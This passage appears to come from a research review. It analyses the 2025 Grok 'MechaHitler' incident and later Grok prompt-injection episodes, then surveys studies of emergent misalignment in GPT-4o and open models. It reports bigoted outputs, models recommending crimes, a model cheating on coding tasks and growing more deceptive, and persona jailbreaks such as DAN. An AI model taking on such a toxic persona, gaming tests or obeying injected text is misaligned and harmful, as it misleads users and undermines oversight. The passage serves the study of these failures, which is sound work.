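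xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. The first change was public. According to The Verge's report *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, xAI added several lines to its published system prompt at 7:01 pm Eastern time on 6 July. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that second line after the outburst, and many people took it for the cause.

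xAI disclosed the other change on 12 July, when it apologised. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds the @grok bot had added a set of old instructions to its input. They stayed there for 16 hours, until roughly when xAI switched the bot off. xAI's staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of the input to see which ones matter, and blamed three instructions. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduces them. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

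xAI said these instructions made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company describing the bot as "susceptible to existing X user posts". xAI blamed the system prompt and the context together, and stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

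The timing fits this account fairly well. The "politically incorrect" line had been in the published prompt for about 31 hours when the old instructions arrived, and xAI noticed the bad posts the next morning. The line did have some effect. The New York Times tested Grok with different versions of the prompt, and The Decoder reports that after the 6 July change, Grok began to associate the left with more political violence since 2016. But that is a much smaller change than praising Hitler. The Decoder also reports that the prompt for Grok 4, the next model, still permitted politically incorrect statements after xAI had withdrawn the permission from Grok 3. If the line were enough by itself, Grok 4 should have produced similar posts. This is only moderate evidence, though, because Grok 4 was a different model with a different prompt.

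Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, also doubted that the published line was the cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he says that relying on one system prompt to restrain Grok would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". He thought a change in training was more likely. But he spoke before xAI disclosed the old instructions, so he was judging much weaker prompt changes than Grok actually received.

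### What a short instruction can call up

The three instructions total a few dozen words, and none mentions Jews, Hitler or a video game. Yet Grok's posts contained a detailed style of bigotry, including a stock phrase that the far right uses to blame Jews for bad news. One possible explanation for this detail is that Grok had already learned the whole character and the instructions merely selected it.

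Several writers have made versions of this argument. According to The American Prospect (2025), training a model to be anti-woke activates "every antisocial association in the English language", including cruelty and dishonesty as well as racism. Goedecke suggests that a model can easily role-play personalities that appear often enough in its training data, because they act as attractors. Tufekci, in *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, writes that the training data for such models includes the vilest parts of the internet.

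The persona selection model makes the argument more precise. If the instruction and the thread are independent pieces of evidence about who is writing, then:

odds(troll | instruction, thread) = odds(troll) × L(instruction) × L(thread)

Each L is how many times better that piece of text fits a troll than a helpful assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a troll start at 1 to 999, the instruction fits a troll 200 times better, and a hostile thread fits one 20 times better. The instruction alone raises the troll's probability from 0.1% to about 17%, and adding the thread raises it to about 80%. But if the model never learned such a character, the starting odds are zero, and no instruction can raise them.

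In that form, the argument is hard to dispute but not very informative, because any large web corpus will contain some antisemitic text. The more interesting claim is that the traits come together, so a developer who asks for bluntness also gets bigotry. xAI's ablations fit this claim poorly. The old instructions also told Grok to be "maximally based", where "based" is internet slang for being admirably unconcerned with what others think. If the instructions worked by evoking a character from forum culture, that word should have had one of the strongest effects, yet xAI didn't list it among the lines responsible. xAI gave no numbers, so the word may have had an effect too small for it to report.

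### Copying from the thread

The rival reading is that Grok had no particular character that day and copied the text it was given. Musk gave a similar explanation, quoted by PolitiFact, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". Two of the three instructions that xAI blamed are about fitting in with a conversation rather than having opinions.

Some of the posts support this reading. Grok identified a woman in a screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" although her name tag showed a different name. A troll account on X had been using that name, and Grok appeared to have been interacting with it in another thread. On the same day, Grok posted obscene attacks on Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, but also criticised the main party opposing him. A fixed far-right character would probably have spared that party, so these posts better fit a character that joins in with whoever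 is talking.

But copying can't easily account for everything. Engadget describes some of the hateful rhetoric as unprompted, and Messing thought user manipulation explained only part of it. Tay could follow "repeat after me" without having learned how trolls talk, but a model that adds a new sneer to a sneering post relies on something it learned in training, even if it is imitating the post.

The most plausible explanation for Grok's posts on 8 July therefore combines three causes. The threads supplied many of the targets and much of the tone, the instructions told Grok to go along with them, and training gave it the ability to do so fluently. The main open question is how far Grok would have gone in a friendly thread, and the answer affects whether developers should filter out forum text or keep it. Filtering should help if the instructions triggered a bigoted character that Grok had already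 learned from such text. It would help less if Grok mostly followed its context, and it could backfire, because a model that doesn't recognise a coded antisemitic phrase can't tell that it should avoid repeating it.

### Later incidents

The context route is much clearer in the next case, which came within days. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the searches "picked up a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'". Grok's posts of 8 July had become web text, and a newer model read them as information about itself. xAI responded by changing the prompt, but the same text could also end up in a future pretraining corpus, and changing the prompt wouldn't remove it from there.

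In November 2025, users goaded Grok into absurd praise of Musk, including a claim that he would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". In August 2026, users got Grok to post false accusations of a serious crime against Musk and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok attributed this to prompt injection, in which a model treats text it was given as material to read as an instruction to follow. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, states that users had put the claims in their own profiles and in effect made the bot repeat them.

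A chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence. CBS News reports that in July 2025 Grok attributed its Hitler posts to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later blamed instructions and said the model wasn't the cause. The detail about profiles is better evidence that the August posts came through the context. If so, they closely resemble the posts that Tay's users produced with "repeat after me" ten years earlier.

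### What outsiders can't check

Nobody outside xAI knows how much forum text Grok's corpus contained, or which X posts it included. Engadget notes that xAI trains on X posts and that the site's users have moved to the right under Musk, so the data may have become more hateful over time. But a gradual change in the data wouldn't explain why Grok changed suddenly after one update. Musk blames the data for a slant to the left. The day after xAI's apology, he complained in a post that Maginative reproduces that the internet has far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing.

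It's also unclear what else changed that week. The Verge noted that xAI may have made changes to Grok that it didn't publish. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), US lawmakers asked whether xAI had tested the July update differently from earlier ones, and whether tests before release had shown any warning signs. A former employee told The Irish Times (2025) that staff were trying to force Grok towards particular views without sufficient safety testing.

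Researchers with access to the model could settle part of this by giving it the old instructions with a hateful thread, then with a friendly one, and checking whether the bigotry persisted. That would help show whether the character came from the instructions or the thread, but not where the model had learned it. Messing points out that even Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, come without a full account of their pretraining data. To find out whether Grok learned its bigoted character from imageboards, X or somewhere else, researchers would need its training data and, ideally, a second model trained without the suspect text.

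## Toxic and sarcastic characters inside GPT-4o

Unlike Grok's critics, researchers at OpenAI could look inside their model to see where bad character came from. In June 2025, they reported that GPT-4o contains a feature for a "toxic persona" and several for sarcasm. They found these while trying to explain emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

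### Insecure code and its side effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes the assistant didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code and also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming.

The test questions were short and open-ended. One asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another was a message from a bored user. A second model, the judge, gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The incoherence rate is the share of answers that don't make sense.

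GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight of the questions and 6% of the time on a longer list of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues registered the 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards, because they showed interesting behaviour. So 6% is the better estimate of how often the model gave misaligned answers.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. When they fine-tuned on that version, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The persona selection model explains this because the likelihood P(y | x, c) depends on the request x as well as the answer y. A helpful assistant will write insecure code for a teacher who asks for it, but someone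 who inserts it unasked is probably malicious or careless.

### Bad advice on other subjects

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and then answer each question correctly, subtly wrongly and obviously wrongly. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct sets didn't. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The model trained on bad car advice starts its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

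Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in four of the domains. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so rewards seem unlikely to teach a model a whole new character. The researchers suggest that training instead strengthened a representation the model already had. They looked for this representation in GPT-4o's activations.

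### From 2.1 million features to ten

They first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active on any one token. They used the base model because they expected the concepts that matter for this kind of generalisation to form during pretraining.

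Next, they applied the autoencoder to the finished assistant, before and after fine-tuning on bad data, while it processed 44 of Betley and colleagues' test questions. For each feature j, they calculated how much its average activation a had changed:

Δⱼ = mean(aⱼ after fine-tuning) − mean(aⱼ before fine-tuning)

They averaged this over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice. Then they ranked the features by the increase and kept the top 1,000 as candidates. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

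A feature can increase without causing anything. The researchers therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate. They used the same strength for all 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these they tried 15 strengths, and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The ten features that produced the most misalignment under these conditions were:

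| Feature | Label | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends unethical or reckless schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer banter |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
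| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about many pop-culture franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | Texts of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something important |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

The researchers wrote these labels after reading the passages that activated each feature most, with help from automatic descriptions by OpenAI's o3 model. The labels are therefore interpretations, and some, such as "miscellaneous fiction", are vague. But the four features that steer misalignment most strongly (#10, #89, #31 and #55) have fairly clear meanings, and three of them are about sarcasm.

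### The toxic persona

Feature #10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. OpenAI gives three examples. In one, a German fighter pilot laughs about firing on a crowd in an English market square. In another, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to trap Harry into marriage. In the third, a fictional man promotes a four-step system for seducing any woman.

None of these passages depends on slurs or swearing, so the feature seems to track persona more than toxicity.

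The examples don't settle whether GPT-4o learned the character from forums. They come from WebText, the collection of Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, not from GPT-4o's pretraining data. Few imageboard threads would appear in WebText, so the absence of 4chan from the published examples is only weak evidence that GPT-4o didn't learn the character there. The examples do show that war transcripts and fan fiction can also evoke the character, so removing imageboards from a corpus wouldn't remove every source of it.

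In chat logs, the toxic persona feature is most active on jailbreaks, particularly those that tell the assistant to adopt a different persona. Wang and colleagues found that the feature's peak activation was higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. So a user who asks for a character without rules seems to activate much the same thing as training on bad car advice does.

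### Why jokes and malice look alike

Many of the ten features involve sarcasm, although the researchers had asked for wrong answers, not funny ones. This may be because much of the terrible advice on the web is satire, which can share many sentences with sincerely malicious advice. The passages that most activate the "sarcastic advice" feature include a parody of a yoga lesson that tells readers to push through unbearable pain, and a mock guide for executives who want a hostile workplace.

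Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives a 90% probability to a patient helper character, 9% to a sarcastic joker and 1% to a malicious adviser. The helper would give a certain piece of bad advice one time in a hundred, and the other two would each give it half the time. After one training example with that advice, the helper falls to about 15%, the joker rises to about 76% and the malicious adviser rises to about 8%. The joker is still nine times as likely as the malicious adviser, because both were equally likely to give that advice.

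Ironic text can therefore affect an assistant in two ways. A corpus with many jokers makes a joking character more likely from the start, which is dangerous because a user asking about chest pain may take a deadpan answer seriously. Jokes could also strengthen the malicious character if nothing in them shows that they are jokes, as with the claim that unrinsed rice improves night vision when it is separated from its thread.

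We should be able to use how blatant the advice is to help separate the two characters, since jokers tend to exaggerate and saboteurs prefer to avoid notice. The GPT-4o results fit this reasonably well. Models trained on obviously wrong advice, such as never seeing a doctor, had more activity in the "sarcasm/satire" and "sarcasm in fiction" features and gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice instead activated the "understatement" feature and led to slightly more misalignment.

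The grading may explain part of that last difference. OpenAI's grader had a separate category for satirical or absurd answers, which it didn't count as misaligned. It was instructed not to use this category for harmful answers, even if they looked like jokes, so a cruel joke still counted in full toward the misalignment score. That is a sensible rule for judging a product, since the user may follow the advice whether or not it's a joke. But it means we can't use the score to determine how often the model had taken on a malicious character and how often a sarcastic one.

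### What happens when researchers turn the features up or down

Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a comically evil character. When offered a single wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, it almost completely suppressed the effects of training on insecure code, but the model trained on bad legal advice remained partly misaligned. OpenAI calls strong steering a "blunt instrument" because it also made some answers incoherent or cut them off.

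The toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, whereas the "sarcasm/satire" feature did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any fine-tuned model, so these models are more accurately described as mixtures of several bad characters than as a single one.

Wang and colleagues also tested the link between the toxic persona and the training data more directly, by steering the original GPT-4o towards this persona and measuring how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Its loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism. Fine-tuning minimises the loss, and making the toxic persona more active is one way to lower it, so the training strengthens the persona.

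Reasoning models provide a different kind of evidence because they write out their reasoning before they answer. In its reasoning, the original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned other characters, including a "bad boy persona", an "edgy persona", AntiGPT and DAN. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a character that internet users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. o3-mini presumably learned the name from web text, and it mentioned DAN without a user asking for the character. These mentions show which characters the model could draw on, but written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what caused an answer.

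### Early warnings and quick repairs

Developers would like to notice such a shift before it affects users. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. The model became misaligned once 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% contained insecure code. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

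The feature's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive than its counterpart on other tests. Finding the right feature was easier here than it would be in practice, because the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100.

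Filtering all toxic speakers out of a model's pretraining corpus might make the model less likely to become one, but it might also leave developers without a clear toxic persona feature to monitor.

The misalignment seemed surprisingly easy to reverse. OpenAI reports that fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5% after 35 steps, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. However, the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level after training on health advice, and some other bad behaviours took much longer to fade.

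A later experiment gives some reason for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared. The same check is worth making on GPT-4o, since a model that has only learned to write in a different format could look as if its character had recovered.

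### Text that people wrote

Models wrote almost all of the bad advice in these experiments, but people write forum text, so the effect of bad human text matters more here. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from public software, wrong solutions to maths problems, and a collection of questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content rules. They also used harmless human data for comparison.

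Some of these models had moderate to high misalignment scores, but they were also incoherent. When the researchers considered only models with low incoherence, the standard GPT-4o scored below 1% for misalignment on every dataset. Bad human data did only slightly more damage than good human data, and the toxic persona feature was hardly active. One model trained on harmless Python functions told a user with a trespassing neighbour to put up a sign and then urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. This answer is more like a forum joke than the steered model's enslavement fantasies.

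The other condition was a model that was already slightly misaligned. OpenAI had a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that it had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version scored 7% before any further fine-tuning, mainly because of a few narrow behaviours, such as recommending suicide to people with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human data as much as tripled the score, and nearly all of the increase came from these behaviours.

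In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) got a different result with actual posts from a question-and-answer forum. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on two datasets of answers to chemistry questions, one with the highest-voted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

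The two results partly agree. Even the best chemistry answers had some effect, so part of the change probably comes from training a polished assistant on human writing of any quality, which is roughly what OpenAI saw too. The extra harm from the downvoted answers is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's small and inconsistent difference between good and bad human data. It could come from the choice of model or from the scoring, since one of Zhang and colleagues' scores measures harm regardless of whether an answer makes sense.

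Bad chemistry answers also differ from trolling. Experiments with profanity come closer to how people write on forums, but neither of these two studies included any. The two studies suggest that bad answers written by people have a weaker effect than a model's deliberately bad advice, perhaps because people who get something wrong are usually trying to get it right. If so, a troll's deliberately bad advice might behave more like OpenAI's synthetic data than like its human data.

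### Choosing a bad character or losing track of characters

OpenAI's explanation amounts to persona selection. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms a model uses to tell characters apart and keep them consistent, so that its concepts of "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful" blur together.

In one experiment, models played 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each character answered 30 items from a questionnaire on moral values ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose one of the extremes, 0 or 5, in 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The characters also became less consistent between repetitions, with a measure of consistency falling by an average of 75%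 after insecure code and 60% after secure code across four model families. None of the families showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so the models hadn't simply become worse at everything.

The comparison with secure code shows that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. The internal evidence is also modest. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer effective directions after fine-tuning on insecure code, but the difference from fine-tuning on secure code was about seven percentage points in the final layer and only half a point on average over all layers.

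The questionnaire without role-play provides a stronger argument for collapse. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models' ratings for care and fairness fell. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated care, fairness and nearly everything else highly. If they had just turned into one of those toxic characters, we would expect them to rate care and fairness lower. A manipulative character might claim to value fairness, so this result doesn't rule out selection, but it is evidence against the simplest version of it.

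Collapse alone doesn't easily explain the steering results. The toxic persona feature existed in GPT-4o before any harmful fine-tuning, and turning it up was enough to produce the bad behaviour. Turning it down removed much of that behaviour from the damaged models, which would be strange if the main problem was a general loss of structure. Costa and Vicente themselves regard the two processes as compatible, which seems right.

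Removing toxic speakers from the corpus would leave fewer toxic characters to select, so filtering would help more if selection is the main cause than if collapse is. With collapse, a model could blur helpful and harmful behaviour together without having learned any especially toxic character.

### Whether a persona explains anything

Some researchers doubt that characters are the right level of explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona framework may be "more high level and correlational than mechanistic", and look at more ordinary properties of fine-tuning. They found that misalignment generally increases as the model fits its bad training data more closely. Changing the learning rate schedule didn't produce a model that fitted the data equally well with much less misalignment. They also found that the more a test question's activations overlap with those of the training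 questions, the more similarly fine-tuning affects them.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful for prompts closer to that centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told the original models to act evil, distance had no consistent relationship with harm. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona.

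That conclusion is sound, but few defenders of the persona account need to claim that there is a general switch. In the persona selection model, the weight on each character depends on the conversation so far. A model that has learned to give more weight to a bad adviser in conversations about medicine could do the same in similar conversations and still favor a helpful assistant elsewhere. Distance would then predict where the bad character appears, and features like #10 would describe what that character is like.

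Li and colleagues also took a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction associated with misalignment, which lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction they had found in a version trained on insecure code, the medical-advice model's rate rose to 15.3%. This result is harder to explain than their first, because if both datasets had strengthened the same toxic character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate. In GPT-4o, by contrast, the toxic persona feature rose in all of the misaligned versions, although insecure code produced the most unusual pattern there too.

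Nadaf, however, found evidence for a shared structure that exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers to read, describing the speaker as reckless in one case and careful in the other, and recorded the difference in activations. The resulting directions were similar across four unrelated subjects and mostly separate from the directions for writing style. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But blocking the speaker directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was training on, so it isn't a practical remedy. And because Nadaf started from a model already trained as an assistant, the experiment can't show that the structure came from pretraining.

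### How well the effect holds up in newer models

Misalignment has appeared reliably in GPT-4o, and Schreiber and Goldstein found it there again. But it appeared in both of their training runs for only 2 of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest they tested. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, they could have avoided it by stopping early while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

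Costa and Vicente report some of the clearest results in larger models, including Qwen3.5, from 2026. These are average alignment scores out of 100 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions:

| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

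The figure for Qwen3.5 may be unreliable, because the model's average coherence fell from 97 to 43 after training on insecure code, and the judge could give a valid alignment score to only 140 of its 240 answers. But Li and colleagues also induced misalignment in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

The broadest test so far suggests that some recent models are more resistant. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They expressed each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.57, although it also lost some general ability, while Gemma 4 averaged 0.08 and Qwen3.8 averaged 0.001.

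The low scores for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 are less reassuring than they look. Gemma 4 scored 0.43 for deception, and its low average comes from the other seven behaviours. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8 with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model instead of all its parameters. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and in 48 of its 64 layers these additions didn't reach the part that combines information from different tokens. Its low score may therefore be due more to the fine-tuning method than to resistance to the bad character.

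The fine-tuning method matters in older models too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training on insecure code, but only 0.3% of the time after training all the parameters on the same data.

Even the security-course control, which was important evidence that implied intent matters, hasn't given the same result in every experiment. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B, the educational version of the code produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, slightly more than the 1.8% to 5.2% from the insecure version. The insecure version did push the model slightly further towards misaligned answers in the first step of training. Smaller models may be worse at working out what an answer implies about its author, in which case the persona account would apply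 best to the largest models.

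## Tracing harmful characters to web documents

OpenAI showed that GPT-4o had a toxic persona feature before any harmful fine-tuning, but the few examples of matching text it published came from the training data of a much older model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn (2026) searched a million web pages for the text that most strongly activates similar features in four open models. They then fine-tuned models on some of those pages to see whether the pages alone could produce a harmful character.

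### Finding the features

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, all of them already trained as assistants. The Bonn researchers fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another copy on good advice about the same subject. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation in the good-advice copy from its average in the bad-advice copy. This mostly cancels out the changes that any fine-tuning would cause, some of which remain when fine-tuned models are compared with the original, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

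In every model, bad advice raised features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and lowered features for refusals, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to character, so the researchers read the labels and picked about 30 per model, favouring labels about jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation or mockery. This selection partly determined what they found later. The labels were still a useful guide, since steering three of the models with random features from the same top 200 produced almost no coherent misaligned answers. But the researchers could have missed an important feature with an unremarkable label.

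Of the 126 selected features, 25 made a well-behaved copy of the model misaligned when turned up. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, which is most active on requests to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil version of itself. Steering with it gave 62% misaligned answers and just under 10% incoherent ones, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice never gave more than 35% misaligned answers in any of the models. The steered Gemma called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans, although it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. In Llama and Qwen, the strongest single features gave 25% and 16% misaligned answers, compared with 27% in each after fine-tuning on bad security advice. These rates are probably on the high side because they all come from Betley and colleagues' eight hand-picked questions.

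Bad advice seems to strengthen a mocking voice more than a villainous one, although the villainous voice leads to more misaligned answers once it is active. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise had the fourth- or fifth-largest increase after each kind of bad advice, but steering with it made at most 10% of answers misaligned. A feature for villainous declarations of power increased much less, but steering with it made about 35% misaligned.

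### Ranking a million pages

The developers of these four models haven't published their pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues therefore used a stand-in, Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. They sampled one million pages from its web crawl, spread equally over 24 topics. For each page y and feature i, they averaged the feature's activation over all the tokens on the page:

Zᵢ(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ aᵢ(yₜ)

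Here |y| is the number of tokens and aᵢ(yₜ) is the feature's activation on token t. They ranked the pages this way for 23 of the features. Average activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the 1,000th page and the 30,000th, so they took the top 1,000 to represent what each feature responds to.

They ranked pages by the feature's average activation because a page's peak may reflect only one striking word. But averaging lowers the rank of forum threads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 2,000-token thread contains one malicious post of 50 tokens. If the feature has an activation of 8 on that post and 0 elsewhere, the thread's average is 0.2. A 400-token fan page about a villain, with an activation of 2 throughout, averages 2.0 and ranks far above the thread. The method is therefore good at finding pages with a consistent tone but bad at finding a single troll among ordinary users.

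Because the pages are split equally between topics, the results show which kinds of page activate a feature, but not how much of that material is in a model's pretraining data.

### What the corpus could contain

The search couldn't have found toxic pages if someone had already removed them. Dolma 3, unlike its predecessor, had no toxicity classifier. *Dolma* (2024), the report on that earlier corpus, describes filters for hateful and sexual text but warns that existing methods of predicting toxicity discriminate against minority groups.

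The developers of Dolma 3 screened web addresses for banned words taken from the blocklists of two earlier corpora. *Olmo 3* reports that this step removed only 0.9% of documents. One of the earlier corpora was RefinedWeb, whose developers also judged pages by address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that they wanted to avoid bias against minorities and to keep the legal and medical pages that lists of rude words tend to remove. They also blocked about 4.6 million whole sites, nearly all of them pornographic. Only 390 were blocked for hate or racism, and 244 were chat sites. Even if the developers of Dolma 3 had blocked all of these sites, plenty of hateful, violent and abusive writing would have got through.

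Imageboard text is much less likely to be in Dolma 3. Apart from the web crawl, its pretraining sources are academic papers, code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia, so any 4chan text would have to come from the crawl, which captures only fragments of the site. The developers also used a quality classifier to discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages in each topic, and imageboard posts probably score poorly on it.

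The million pages therefore probably contained a fair amount of toxic text but hardly any from imageboards. Vetter and colleagues don't mention imageboards among the top pages, but that omission is very weak evidence about whether 4chan contributed to the features.

### Villains, abuse and mockery

The top pages were mainly blogs and opinion posts on political or moral subjects, and fandom pages describing fictional characters. Many were about villains who manipulate or dominate others. This pattern was clearest for Gemma 3's harmful jailbreak persona, the feature with the strongest steering effect. The feature responds both to requests for an evil chatbot and to descriptions of evil people in stories, much like GPT-4o's toxic persona feature.

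Other pages dealt with coercive control and submission, including first-person accounts of abuse and vigilante reports that framed violence as self-defence. The accounts of abuse make it harder to use these features as a filter, because someone describing how a partner controlled them is writing about a harmful character from the victim's point of view. A developer who removed every such page would lose some of the best material for recognising abuse.

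The pages that activated the sarcasm features varied widely in topic and genre, and shared only a tone of irony, mockery and cynical criticism. For some of these features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top pages; an even spread over 24 topics would give each about 4%. A developer could remove many of the villains by blocking fandom sites, but could not remove the mockery by blocking particular sites or topics.

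Pornography was unusual in that few pages activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly. Some of these pages contained dark role-play or coercion. Others were advertisements, whose demands to act now apparently resemble a villain's commands.

### Human-written pages against synthetic answers

A page that activates a feature may not be able to change a model's character. As a first check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 pages. The matching feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the pages pushed the models in roughly the expected direction.

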